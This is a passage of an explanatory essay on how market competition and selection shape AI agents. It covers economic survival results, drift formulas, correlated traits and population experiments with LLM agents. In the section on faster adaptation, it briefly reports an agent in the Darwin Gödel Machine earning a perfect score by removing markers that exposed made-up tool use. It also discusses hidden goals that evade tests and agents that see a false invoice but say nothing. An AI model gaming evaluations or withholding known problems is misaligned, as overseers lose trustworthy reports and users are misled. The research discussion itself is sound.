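Real agents may learn from the tosses. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) show that, other things being equal, markets select Bayesian learners who regard the truth as possible and, among these, the ones with fewer unknowns to estimate. Suppose that two agents start with equal wealth, and that one knows the coin is fair while the other initially treats every possible bias as equally likely. After 100 tosses with equal numbers of heads and tails, the learner has about an eighth as much wealth as its rival. After 10,000 tosses, again evenly split, it has about an eightieth, even though its forecasts are nearly perfect by then, because it lost wealth relative to its rival while it was learning.

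If heads and tails again came out even, an agent with a belief fixed at q = 0.51 would be richer than this learner for roughly the first 24,000 tosses. Competition can thus favour a rigid design with a small error over a flexible one that eventually corrects its errors. The calculation assumes that the coin's bias never changes. If it did, a belief built in by the developer could lose the agent a lot of money.

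Patience can offset a false belief. Blume and Easley combine the two in a survival index,

ln(discount factor) − D(p‖q),

and prove that any trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes. The agent that believes q = 0.6 has an index of −0.0406 if its discount factor is 0.98. An agent with perfectly accurate beliefs and a discount factor of 0.95 has an index of −0.0513. The mistaken agent outlasts it, because it consumes 2 per cent of its wealth each round while the accurate agent consumes 5 per cent. The accurate agent's relative wealth halves about every 65 rounds. If these two are the only traders, the price of the heads claim converges to 0.6, and the market ends up with the deviant's mistake.

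The index has no term for what a trader wants. Blume and Easley emphasise that in complete markets even attitudes to risk make no difference to survival. Two AI agents with the same beliefs and the same patience would do equally well even if one wanted to enrich its owner and the other wanted something its owner would find appalling. Goals matter only if they affect patience or judgement, and then selection favours the agent that consumes least and accumulates most. This part of economics therefore gives almost no support to the goals claim, but it does support a version of the performance claim in which performance means forecasting accurately and reinvesting the proceeds.

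### Incomplete markets and noise traders

These results require complete markets, in which traders can buy or sell a claim on every possible event. Each trader sells claims on sequences of tosses it considers impossible and buys more claims on those it expects. If two traders hold different fixed beliefs, each rules out nearly all the infinite sequences that the other expects, so only the accurate trader still holds claims on the sequence that occurs. Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2000 that, in one standard type of economy, if some traders have accurate expectations and all are equally patient, only those with accurate expectations survive. Blume and Easley extended this to any complete market whose total resources stay within fixed bounds.

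Markets for AI services are far from complete. Nobody can buy a claim that pays out whenever a particular assistant conceals a mistake. A customer who suspects the assistant can stop using it, but can't profit from being right the way the accurate trader does.

When markets are incomplete, traders with mistaken beliefs can have an advantage. Some traders may be too optimistic about an asset, save heavily to buy it and push up its price. Traders with accurate beliefs respond to the high price by consuming more now and saving less. Each side acts reasonably given its beliefs, but the optimists accumulate wealth, and Blume and Easley show that they can come to dominate. However, Blume and Easley also report Sandroni's finding that traders with accurate expectations and logarithmic utility keep an advantage even in incomplete markets.

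J. Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann raised a related challenge in a 1990 paper on noise traders, who act on false beliefs as though these were information. They showed that noise traders can earn higher expected returns than traders with accurate beliefs by taking more risk. Blume and Easley object that expected returns don't determine which traders survive. A gamble that triples a trader's wealth half the time and wipes it out the other half has an expected return of 50 per cent, but it ruins nearly everyone who keeps taking it.

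In a second paper, from 1991, De Long and his co-authors argued that overconfident traders can eventually dominate a market. A small example shows how. A coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, and a bookmaker pays even money. Two traders are equally cautious, with a relative risk aversion of 4 (logarithmic utility corresponds to 1). The accurate trader stakes about 5 per cent of its wealth on heads each time. The other believes that heads comes up 80 per cent of the time and stakes about 17 per cent, which is close to the 20 per cent that makes wealth grow fastest. The overconfident trader's wealth typically grows by 2.0 per cent per toss, against 0.9 per cent for the accurate trader, because its overconfidence makes up for its excessive caution.

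This example depends on the bookmaker's fixed odds, and Blume and Easley criticise the assumption of fixed prices in the 1991 paper. If overconfident traders owned most of a market, its prices would reflect their beliefs. Heads would become expensive and tails cheap, and accurate traders could profit from the mispricing. The objection is sound for a whole market in the long run. But an AI agent that manages a small fund hardly moves prices, so an overconfident one could outgrow more accurate rivals for a long time before prices began to move against it.

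### Money pumps need someone to operate them

An agent can have accurate beliefs and still be irrational. Suppose a purchasing agent prefers supplier A to B, B to C, and C to A. It holds a contract with C and will pay £10 to switch to any supplier it prefers. A trader offers it B, then A, then C. The agent accepts all three offers and ends up with its original contract and £30 less. Philosophers and economists call this a money pump and use it to argue that rational preferences cannot be circular.

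Steve Omohundro made a similar argument about AI in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He claimed that self-improving AI systems will tend towards economic rationality, which means choosing as if they maximised the expected value of one consistent utility function. An inconsistent system wastes resources that it could use for its own goals, so it has a reason to repair itself if it can. This process doesn't require competitors, but the system must be able to find and fix its own flaws. It would make AI systems choose consistently, but their goals could still be entirely different.

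The exploitability claim relies on competition instead. Suppose a full trip round the circle costs an agent a fraction k of its wealth, and somebody takes it round in a fraction h of all rounds. Compared with an otherwise identical agent that has consistent preferences, the expected change in the logarithm of its relative wealth is

h ln(1 − k)

per round. If the trip costs 3 per cent and happens in every round, the agent's relative wealth halves in about 23 rounds. If it happens once in a hundred rounds, the halving takes about 2,300. If nobody ever offers the switches, h is zero, and the agent keeps both its money and its circular preferences.

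An agent with circular preferences loses only to an exploiter, who must first discover the circle and will look for it only if the fees would exceed the cost of finding it. A bettor with a false belief about a coin falls behind an accurate rival even when both bet only with a bookmaker who knows nothing about either of them, because the odds cancel when the two are compared.

Even with an active exploiter, competition may remove less oddity than the argument suggests. The purchasing agent could adopt a rule never to return to a supplier it has already paid to leave. The money pump would then stop after two payments, because the agent would refuse to switch from A back to C even though it still prefers C. Competition would favour agents with this rule, so it would change how agents behave but leave their preferences as odd as before.

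### Do rival providers copy or differentiate?

In the coin market, a single true probability fixes the best belief. But AI providers sell to people who want different things, so a product that is wrong for most customers may be right for some. Harold Hotelling's *Stability in Competition* (1929) is the classic source for the view that rivals still become alike. In the simplest version, two shops sell the same goods at the same fixed price on a street one kilometre long. Customers are spread evenly along the street and go to the nearer shop. With the shops 250 and 750 metres from one end, each gets half the trade. If the first moves to 650 metres, it gets 70 per cent. The second can then gain customers by moving just past the first, and one shop or the other can always gain by moving until both are in the middle.

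The average customer now walks 250 metres instead of 125. If the street represents a range of manners, from blunt to flattering, the model predicts two moderately polite assistants and none suited to people at either end. But this version leaves out price competition. Identical shops side by side would undercut each other until neither made a profit, which gives each a reason to move away.

In *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, Raghavan (2024) models competition that rewards being different. The competitors are people who use AI tools to make things such as advertisements, and their output loses value when it resembles everyone else's. Each of n producers draws one output from a tool. An output of type k is worth d if only one producer offers it, and d/C^γ to each producer if C of them do. γ sets how much value producers lose by offering the same type. Raghavan assumes that everyone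 asks for the same thing and that a given tool always ranks the possible outputs in the same order, however users word the request. Users can only make the tool's choices more or less varied.

Suppose two producers each choose between an output worth 3 and one worth 2, and split the value equally if they choose the same one (γ = 1). A producer with no rival would always choose the first output. With a rival, each chooses it with probability 4/5 in equilibrium, where neither gains by changing. Total value would be highest if each chose it with probability 3/5. Raghavan proves that, in general in his setting, more producers or a heavier penalty for choosing the same output make the outputs more diverse, but never more diverse than would maximize total value.

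He then lets producers choose among tools. A tool that is best for a lone user can end up with fewer users than its rival once many people compete. Given enough competitors, every tool with an imperfect ranking would lose some users to some possible rival. But if two tools differ only in that the second ranks a worthless answer first, nobody uses the second. Competition among tools thus removes a tool that makes all of its rival's mistakes plus another, but can keep a tool that makes different mistakes from its rival.

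Raghavan tested the theory with Scattergories, a word game in which players name, say, a fish beginning with S and score only if nobody else gives the same answer. He sampled answers from six small open language models to 25 such prompts, used a seventh model to judge them, and calculated which model and degree of randomness players would choose. Llama 3.1 was the best choice for a single player, with 92 per cent valid answers against 68 per cent for Phi 3.5. With more players, a clear majority chose Phi 3.5. At high randomness, Llama 3.1 mainly produced a greater variety of wrong answers, while Phi 3.5 produced more right ones. Llama 3.2 did worse than Llama 3.1 at every level of competition, but a small share of players still chose it.

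Four image generators produced a similar result. Each drew app icons from written descriptions, and the icon closest to the real one won. The generator with the best average could not exclude the others once enough producers competed. These shares are calculated from the models' outputs, so they show what self-interested users would choose under the rules of the game, not what buyers did. The rules also penalise similarity, but Raghavan notes that conformity can be an advantage in other markets, such as those where products work better together. A company that buys an accounting agent, for example, may prefer its suppliers to use the same one.

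Many people choose a design program or a cloud service, and the company behind it chooses the AI model. Wei, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Market Games for Generative Models*, analyse a market with three layers. Providers supply a pool of AI models, each platform picks one, and users go to the platform whose model best suits their type, splitting evenly when platforms tie. A platform earns the share of users it attracts, weighted by how well its model serves them. One of their examples starts with two platforms, two user types of equal size and the first two models in this table. The third model arrives later.

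| Model | Quality for type A | Quality for type B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.625 |
| All-rounder | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.825 |
| Newcomer | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.84 |

If both platforms offer the all-rounder, each earns half of 0.825, or about 0.41. A platform that switches to the specialist wins all the type A users and earns half of 0.90, or 0.45, while type B users stay with the all-rounder. The specialist therefore stays in the market despite its much lower average. When Wei and colleagues change the scores so that the weaker model is no longer best for anyone, without changing either model's average, both platforms choose the stronger one.

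The newcomer serves type A slightly better than the specialist does, so the first platform adopts it. The second platform earns 0.40 from type B with the all-rounder but would earn 0.42 by adopting the newcomer and sharing all users with the first platform, so it switches too. Both platforms now offer the same model, and average quality for users has fallen from 0.85 to 0.84. The newcomer has displaced both the specialist and the all-rounder, even though the all-rounder served type B, half of the users, better than the newcomer does.

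Convergence is more likely when one group of users dominates. Wei and colleagues show that every platform can settle on the same model if that model has a sufficient lead with a large enough group. A group with two-thirds of the users is enough if the lead is at least as big as any difference in quality elsewhere. They also simulated platforms choosing among five versions of an image generator, each trained towards particular subjects. Adding a version made the market more varied only if it was distinct from the existing ones, and adding a close substitute for the leader made the platforms more alike. Adding platforms increased variety. In some runs, the platforms kept switching models in a cycle.

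The specialist's position is fragile even without the newcomer. If type A shrinks from 50 to 45 per cent of users, a platform earns 0.405 with the specialist and about 0.411 if it offers the all-rounder and splits the whole market with its rival, so it drops the specialist. With three platforms, each would earn only about 0.27 if all offered the all-rounder, while a platform that switched to the specialist would still earn 0.405. When models are of roughly equal quality, an unusual model needs a share of loyal users larger than about one platform's equal share of the market. More platforms lower that threshold, so stronger competition in this market can preserve an unusual model that a duopoly would drop.

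## Population models: chance, niches and traits carried along

The number of competitors also determines how far luck can override merit. Suppose that nine developers each sell one assistant, and that in every round each developer picks one of the nine at random to copy. One assistant has an unusual memory system that does not affect any developer's choice. On average, one of the next nine assistants will have that memory system, but there is a 35 per cent chance that no developer copies it and it disappears. If the memory system instead gives its assistant 5 per cent less weight than each of the others in every choice, the chance that it disappears in the first round rises only to 36 per cent.

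Such changes are called drift. *Structural Drift*, a paper on sequential learning, explains why drift ends in uniformity even though it favours no variant. Random sampling moves a variant's share up and down until it reaches zero or 100 per cent. The share then stays there because no variation remains.

### Takeover by luck

The population geneticist Motoo Kimura derived the probability u that one new variant eventually replaces all the others. In a population of N competitors it is approximately

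u = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns)),

where s is the variant's fitness advantage and is negative if the variant is at a disadvantage. As s approaches zero, u approaches 1/N. According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief from the intergovernmental economic organisation, 9 developers offered language models for cognitive tasks in January 2024 and 47 did in April 2026. If these counts stand in for N, the formula gives the following chances of takeover.

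| Competitors | 5% disadvantage | No effect on fitness | 5% advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 7.2% | 11.1% | 16.0% |
| 47 | 0.1% | 2.1% | 9.6% |

The disadvantage reduces a variant's chances by about a third among nine competitors and by more than 95 per cent among 47. As a rule of thumb, selection outweighs drift once the disadvantage exceeds 1/N, which is 11 per cent for nine competitors and 2 per cent for 47.

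In the last column, even a variant with a 5 per cent advantage disappears about 84 per cent of the time among nine competitors and 90 per cent among 47, usually because nobody copies it in the first few rounds. An unusual design's disappearance is therefore weak evidence that it was worse. The middle column applies to an alien goal that never shows in behaviour. Such a goal's chance of taking over depends only on the number of competitors.

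A variant is less likely to disappear if several developers have already adopted it. *Selection on metabolic pathway function in the presence of mutation-selection-drift balance* uses Kimura's more general formula, in which the variant can start from any share. If three of nine developers have the memory system, it has a 24 per cent chance of taking over despite the 5 per cent disadvantage.

The number of developers only roughly approximates N. The formula assumes that, apart from the effect of s, all competitors are equally likely to be copied in the next round, whereas real developers mostly copy a few leaders. Biologists handle this with the effective population size, the size of an idealised population that would drift as much as the real one. It is usually smaller than the actual population. If developers copied only the eight that the OECD places at the frontier of price and performance,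 the disadvantaged variant's chance would be 8.6 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

The formula also assumes a constant population, but the number of developers grew by about 44 per cent every six months. *Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations* discusses a formula for growing populations, but it holds only if the population is large and both growth and selection stay below about 10 per cent per generation. A neutral variant that eventually takes over among nine competitors needs about 17 generations on average, according to a formula by Kimura and Tomoko Ohta. That would be eight and a half years at two generations of base models a year, and the market is unlikely to stay the same for that long.

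Drift therefore matters most for leading models, which few organisations make, and least for prompts. In a population of 10,000 prompts that people copy freely, a new variant with a disadvantage of even 0.1 per cent has practically no chance of taking over.

### Traits that travel together

Selection can also change a trait that nobody rewards or punishes. In *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters* (1983), the biologists Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold predict the change in several traits over one generation as

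Δz̄ = Gβ.

Here Δz̄ lists the changes in the average traits. The selection gradient β lists how much relative fitness rises with each trait when the others stay fixed. G is a table of inherited variation, with each trait's variance on the diagonal and the covariances between traits elsewhere.

Take two behaviours of AI assistants, agreeableness and readiness to correct a user's mistakes. Each has a variance of 1, and their covariance is −0.8, so agreeable assistants tend to correct people less. Customers reward agreeableness with a gradient of 0.5 and don't care about corrections, so β is (0.5, 0). The changes are

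agreeableness: 1 × 0.5 + (−0.8) × 0 = 0.5,

readiness to correct: (−0.8) × 0.5 + 1 × 0 = −0.4.

Readiness to correct falls by 0.4 although its own selection gradient is zero. To hold it steady, customers would have to reward corrections with a gradient of 0.4, and agreeableness would then rise by only 0.18. Because the two traits are linked, even customers who value readiness to correct can preserve it only by accepting a smaller gain in agreeableness.

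In AI systems, traits can become linked through training, when a reward for one behaviour alters parameters that also affect another. They can also be linked by common descent. If one base model is best at programming, developers may build hundreds of products on it, and every product inherits the model's other traits, perhaps including an odd goal. Biologists call the genetic version of this hitchhiking. A competitor who borrows the training method but not the model may get the programming skill without the goal, so the borrowing across lineages that Boudry and Friederich describe can separate linked traits.

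AI developers can also change G more easily than animal breeders can. A developer who notices that agreeable models no longer correct users can train on examples in which the model is agreeable and still corrects the user. This helps only with links that somebody has found, and a developer who has never measured the goal can't notice that the goal came along with the programming skill.

### Advantages of rarity

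In the models so far, a variant's fitness doesn't depend on how common it is. Replicator dynamics, a standard model in evolutionary game theory, drops that assumption. A variant's share in the next round is its present share times its fitness, divided by the population's average fitness.

Suppose most AI code reviewers overlook the same faults, and one type with an unusual architecture finds faults the others miss. Ordinary reviewers have a fitness of 1. The unusual type has a fitness of 1.1 − 0.4x, where x is its share of the market, because a second opinion is worth less when many firms already have one. At 1 per cent of the market, the unusual type is about 10 per cent fitter than its rivals, so its share grows. At 50 per cent, it is 10 per cent less fit, and its share falls to about 47 per cent in one round. Its share settles at 25 per cent, a case of Lewontin's stable polymorphism in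 which competition keeps the unusual type in the market but stops it from taking over.

Rare designs are at a disadvantage when products must work together. Suppose an agent sends messages in a new format, and its fitness is 0.95 + 0.2x, where x is the share of agents using that format and the other agents have a fitness of 1. The format shrinks if its share is below 25 per cent and spreads if it is above. *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language* notes that an advantage that grows with frequency makes a new variant less likely to take over and slows its spread, because at first the variant may not improve its bearer's fitness.

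A niche can protect a variant in a similar way. Suppose 10 per cent of users work offline, and developers copy a recurrent model for them 1.5 times as often as a transformer. For everyone else they copy it only 0.95 times as often. Each group buys a fixed number of products, and each round starts with the same mixture of models in both groups. A rare recurrent model then multiplies by

0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 1.005

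per round, so it grows. But if nearly every model were recurrent, a rare transformer would multiply by 0.1/1.5 + 0.9/0.95, or about 1.014, and it would grow as well. Neither can remove the other, and the recurrent model settles at a fifth of the whole market. If the offline group shrinks below about 9 per cent, the recurrent model disappears. It could survive in a smaller group if offline users copied only from one another.

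Changing conditions can protect a minority behaviour even without separate groups of users. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) studies the same kind of lineages as Lo and Zhao, but when an assigned task conflicts with a rule of conduct, its agents either complete the task or follow the rule. In its example, the environment rewards completing the task in 80 per cent of generations and following the rule in the other 20 per cent, so a lineage whose copies all pursue the task has only about an 11 per cent chance of lasting ten generations. If a fifth of the copies follow the rule, some survive in either case. However, copies of one model may well all act alike, which would leave the lineage without this protection.

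### Local peaks and early leads

Competition may fail to produce a better design if every step towards it makes the product worse. Suppose an assistant would gain 10 per cent in fitness from two changes made together but would lose 5 per cent from either one alone. A population that changes one feature at a time cannot reach the better design unless the first change spreads to every competitor by chance (drift), despite lowering fitness. By Kimura's formula, that happens to 7.2 per cent of such changes among nine competitors but only 0.1 per cent among 47. In this respect, unusual designs can be more likely to emerge in a small market than in a large one.

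*From Bad to Good* traces harmful mutations in simulated populations and counts those that spread to at least 95 per cent of the surviving genotypes. It uses Kimura's formula only as a rough guide, partly because the formula assumes that nothing else in a lineage changes before the mutation takes over or disappears. The example with two changes breaks that assumption, since the second change could occur while the first is still rare and keep it from disappearing.

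Early success can matter more than quality if each customer makes a product more useful to the next. The economist W. Brian Arthur modelled this in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model, customers arrive one at a time in random order. They differ in which of two technologies they prefer, but each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it.

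Suppose half of all customers prefer an ordinary assistant and half an unusual one, and customers abandon their favourite only when the other leads by at least six users. The lead changes at random, like heads minus tails in a series of coin tosses, until one assistant is six ahead, which takes 36 customers on average. From then on, everyone chooses the leader. If only 40 per cent of customers prefer the unusual assistant, it still captures the market about 8 per cent of the time. Without increasing returns, it would have kept its 40 per cent. Increasing returns usually eliminate the minority's choice, but occasionally they lead everyone to choose it and protect it from later rivals.

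The OECD sees a risk of this in AI because data feedback, network effects and customer lock-in could strengthen an early lead. So far, however, models have stayed at the frontier for only a few months.

### Faster adaptation, right or wrong

Learning can also make a population uniform without removing anyone. Lo and Zhao compare the speeds of learning and selection, using the model of lineages that choose between two actions. The probability that action *a* succeeds changes from 0.4 to 0.6, so the best behaviour is now choosing *a* 60 per cent of the time. One individual in 10,000 already does this, and the rest still choose *a* 40 per cent of the time. Maladaptation is the loss in log growth, which is again a relative entropy. Lo and Zhao simulate how many generations it takes to fall to 1 per cent of its initial value.

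With selection alone, their Darwinian case, this takes about 145 generations. In the Lamarckian case, the majority also learns from the environment and closes 10 per cent of its remaining gap in each generation, which cuts the time to 22 generations. In the agent-directed case, an agent first produces a variant of itself that closes a random part of the gap, up to half, and then learns as before, which takes 6.2 generations. If an evaluator picks the best of five variants in each generation, the time falls to 4.1 generations, and with twenty variants it falls to about 3.7.

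This ranking has conditions. The fraction λ of the gap that learning closes must satisfy

λ > 1 − e^(−Δ),

where Δ is the log-growth advantage of the individuals that are already well adapted. Here Δ is about 0.081, so λ must exceed 7.8 per cent. If it is only 1 per cent, the Lamarckian population needs 223 generations, longer than selection alone, because slow learning gradually erodes the difference on which selection acts. The proven ranking of times also applies only when the target for reducing maladaptation is strict enough. And the agent-directed case assumes that every variant is an improvement, which makes search look better than it would be if many attempts did harm.

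The rare, well-adapted individuals behave unusually. Under selection alone, their descendants take over. In the Lamarckian case, the majority catches up so quickly that these lineages typically grow only from 0.01 per cent of the population to about 0.015 per cent, by a calculation from the model's equations. Counting lineages would show almost no selection, although nearly the whole population had come to behave as the rare individuals did.

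Search also speeds up movement towards a wrong target. If the evaluator favours choosing a 65 per cent of the time instead of 60, the agent comes close to 65 per cent in about six generations, and sooner with more variants. Selection on real outcomes still favours the few individuals at 60 per cent, but they need about 1,700 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to half the population. If the evaluator's target is 80 per cent, they need only about 90 generations, so a small error in a test can last far longer than a large one.

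This correction also requires that some systems with the right behaviour remain. If every developer screens models with the same faulty benchmark, they will reject the accurate minority before real outcomes can favour it. Lo and Zhao give an example of a faulty test from the Darwin Gödel Machine, where one agent earned a perfect score by removing the markers that would have revealed made-up tool use. Rapid convergence alone is therefore not evidence that a population has eliminated its bad designs.

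### Selection among model lineages

*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) examines what a population of language models would converge on. A model predicts less accurately if it treats two situations alike when they call for different next words. Dalla Riva proves that a model can reach the lowest possible prediction error only if it distinguishes all the situations that its training text distinguishes.

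His proposition on model lineages extends this to competition. The competing units are whole trained models, and training a model counts as its development. The proposition requires that successors inherit most of how their parents distinguish situations, that developers choose parents in proportion to fitness, and that fitness depends only on performance at a stable set of tasks. Selection then favours, on average, models that confuse fewer of the situations that matter for those tasks. This supports the performance claim, including for unusual behaviour that results from such confusion.

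The proposition assumes that a variant's fitness does not depend on how common it is, which excludes any advantage from being rare. It also assumes that all models face the same tasks, which excludes niches. Dalla Riva says his assumptions are more plausible for small laboratory populations than for commercial markets.

In one of his experiments, very small transformers learned to predict code in Lisp, a programming language full of nested brackets. Each lineage inherited a training recipe that set how much of the code kept its brackets. The test measured whether a model predicted correct code better than the same code with its brackets shuffled. Models trained without brackets scored −0.002, those trained with brackets in a tenth of the code scored 0.46, and those trained with brackets throughout scored 0.78. Selection on this score raised the average share of code with brackets from 0.47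 to 0.89 in 25 generations.

The experiment shows that competition between lineages can spread a training method that nobody rewarded directly. But the method spread because it improved the skill being tested, so the result is weak evidence about traits the test doesn't measure. Dalla Riva also cautions that selection does not necessarily favour more of a kind of training if that training improves a proxy but worsens performance on the target.

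His theorems also imply that a model can keep or drop distinctions that no task requires without changing its prediction error, so selection on that error favors neither. The simplest of the best models would drop them, but a model doesn't have to be simple to have low prediction error. Two models can also agree on every situation in training and disagree on others. Among small models trained on English, French and German, disagreement rose when Dalla Riva tested them on Italian and Finnish, and rose further on the Voynich manuscript, a text in an undeciphered script.

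New kinds of tasks narrow this freedom because they can force models to distinguish more situations. For example, an accounting agent whose odd goal affects its behaviour only during a bank failure could pass every test that involves only solvent banks. A test with a failing bank might expose the goal, if someone thought to include one. But as Dalla Riva points out, a model that makes every distinction its tasks require can still mislead its users. An agent may be able to tell a true invoice from a false one and still not report the difference.

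## Experiments with competing AI agents

In an experiment, researchers can decide what earns money and then see which agents remain. An agent that recognises a false invoice but says nothing, for example, loses business only if somebody pays for the warning. Some researchers have used whole populations, in which successful agents are copied and unsuccessful ones drop out. Others have trained or rewritten a single agent to make it win, which is learning under competitive pressure rather than selection among agents.

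### Twenty agents in two markets

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, published by Charlie Pilgrim and three colleagues in October 2026, reports the clearest population experiment. Each run started with twenty agents that all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, which were variations on one instruction to answer arithmetic questions. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same problem, such as multiplying two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtracting one product from the other. Each agent began with 1,000 units of an invented currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

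One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer and did not charge for length. The other had no fine for wrong answers but charged agents one unit for every token they produced (a token is a word or part of a word). An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt, and the experimenters removed it. To replace it, they picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation". Neither the agents nor the rewriting model knew what the market paid for, so no agent could plan for it.

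In the market that fined errors, an agent made money only if it got more than 80 per cent of its answers right, and three wrong answers at the start were enough to bankrupt it. In the market that charged for tokens, it had to use fewer than 100 per answer to make money. The founders averaged 37 per cent accuracy and about 310 tokens per answer, so in either market a typical founder lost more than 200 units a round and could expect to last about five rounds.

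Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral condition without payments or bankruptcies. In every round they removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of other agents, also chosen at random. The table gives averages over ten runs of each condition.

| | Fines for errors | Charge for tokens | No selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first and last round | 37% → 94% | 37% → 10% | 38% → 67% |
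| Tokens per answer, first and last round | 312 → 443 | 309 → 160 | 310 → 383 |
| Agents replaced per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |
| Founding lineages left, out of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Largest lineage's share of agents | 47% | 93% | 32% |

Rewriting a prompt can push behaviour in one direction by itself, so the neutral condition is needed as a comparison. Accuracy rose by 29 points there although nothing rewarded it, but with only ten runs, this rise could be chance (p = 0.12). If the rise is real, about half of the 57-point improvement in the market with fines might have happened without any market. The difference between 94 per cent accuracy in that market and 67 per cent in the neutral condition is statistically significant and can be attributed to selection. The market's longer answers can't be, because their length of 443 tokens is too close to the neutral condition's 383. The comparison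 strengthens the result from the market that charged for tokens. Accuracy there ended 57 points below the neutral condition, so selection more than cancelled any effect of the rewriting.

This baseline also matters for interpreting the lineage losses. Random removal alone eliminated about 13 of the 20 founding lineages, so a loss of that size is not by itself evidence that a market rejected them. The market with fines lost slightly more lineages than the neutral condition, even though it had fewer than half as many replacements. The evidence of selection is much stronger when tokens cost money. In eight of the ten runs, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral condition.

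The two markets started with the same kind of agent, but their different price rules led to opposite kinds. Late prompts in the market with fines included "You are a rigorous mathematics assistant", while late prompts in the other included "You are a silent calculator". An agent that worked through the problem step by step was normal in the market with fines but unusual and expensive in the other.

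A market could also fine agents for errors and charge them for tokens. On average in the final rounds, an accurate agent made errors 6 per cent of the time and used 443 tokens, while a silent one made errors 90 per cent of the time and used 160. At one unit per token, the accurate agent loses less money if the fine per error is above about 337 units, and the silent agent loses less if it is below. A modest change in the fine near that level could therefore change which agent competition removes.

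Accuracy collapsed in the second market although no rule penalised it. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use correlated at 0.82, so selection on one also changed the other, as Lande and Arnold's equation for correlated traits predicts. Pilgrim and colleagues compare the result, cheap agents with useless answers, to the selfishness that Hendrycks describes, except that no agent was pursuing its own interest. The two markets give conflicting evidence on the performance claim, since competition removed agents that were bad at arithmetic when errors cost money but removed most of the good ones when the buyer paid without checking.

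### Games with cooperators and exploiters

The arithmetic agents never interacted with one another. In a game, an agent's success depends on who else is playing, so a trait that helps it survive among some rivals may eliminate it among others. Vallinder and Hughes made an early attempt to study this in 2024 with an iterated donor game, in which agents decide how much to give to others. According to Pilgrim and colleagues, the better-performing half of the agents survived each of ten generations, and newcomers wrote their strategies after receiving advice from the survivors. Under the same survival rule, cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably increase with Gemini 1.5, and fell with GPT-4o. The study had no neutral condition, so some of the change may have come from how each model tends to rewrite advice.

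Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered language models in tournaments of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. A match lasts several rounds, with a fixed chance of ending after each. The initial population had 24 members, made up of two copies of each of ten hand-written strategies and two language models. One of the written strategies was Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move.

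Every agent played every other agent. Each strategy's number of copies then changed in proportion to the square of its score relative to the average, rounded to the nearest whole number and adjusted to keep the total at 24. After five such phases, the language models had almost always survived. In the one exception, Google's Gemini eliminated OpenAI's model and all but one of its other rivals.

A strategy with a single copy could score 29 per cent below average and still keep that copy, because 0.71 squared is just over 0.5, which rounds up to one. Only the final adjustment could then eliminate the strategy. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each of their four core tournaments only once, so they can't tell how often luck would have changed the outcome.

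The length of the matches affects which behaviour can last. Against an opponent that cooperates until its partner first defects and then always defects, steady cooperation earns 3/p points on average and steady defection earns 5 + (1 − p)/p, where p is the probability that each round is the last. These formulas ignore the experiment's limit of 30 rounds. Cooperation earns more if p is below one half. When p is 10 per cent, cooperation earns 30 points and defection 14. At 75 per cent, which Payne and Alloui-Cros used as a stress test, cooperation earns 4 and defection about 5.3.

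The models played in distinct styles. Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even in hostile environments, with disastrous results. Anthropic's Claude, which entered only the last tournament, was the quickest to forgive and did better than OpenAI's model. These styles couldn't evolve because every copy of a model received the same instructions. The tournaments therefore show that several unusual styles can survive a few rounds of selection, but not whether longer competition would have made the models play alike.

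Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 people who each use an AI assistant. Each user has a model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and an attitude, either Collective or Selfish. The researchers had each model write hundreds of strategies beforehand, in response to words such as "altruistic" or "opportunistic", and then turn them into short programs that the assistants use to play.

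They play three games. In the public goods game, each player keeps one unit or contributes it, and the group shares double the contributions equally. In the collective risk game, everyone receives two units if at least half the group contributes. In the common pool game, players harvest a stock that regrows unless they take too much. After four games, each user compares payoffs with one randomly chosen user and copies that user's model and attitude with probability

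1 / (1 + e^(−(π_other − π_own))),

where π is a payoff on a scale from 0 to 1. Users copy an equally successful peer half the time, and even the largest possible gap raises this only to 73 per cent. Selection is therefore gentle in any one generation, but the simulation runs for 2,000. A user who copies a set-up also draws a new program from the matching set, so a strategy that happened to do well doesn't pass to the next user.

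The following table shows results from the last 100 generations, averaged over 100 runs. Welfare is the group's total payoff, scaled so that the lowest possible total is 0 per cent and the highest is 100 per cent.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
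| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In the public goods game, a contributor gets back half of each unit it contributes in a group of four, but only a thirty-second in a group of 64. Small groups are also more likely to consist entirely of cooperators. If half the users are Collective, a Collective user is grouped with three other Collective users one time in eight, and such groups do very well. A group of 64 will almost never consist of Collective users alone.

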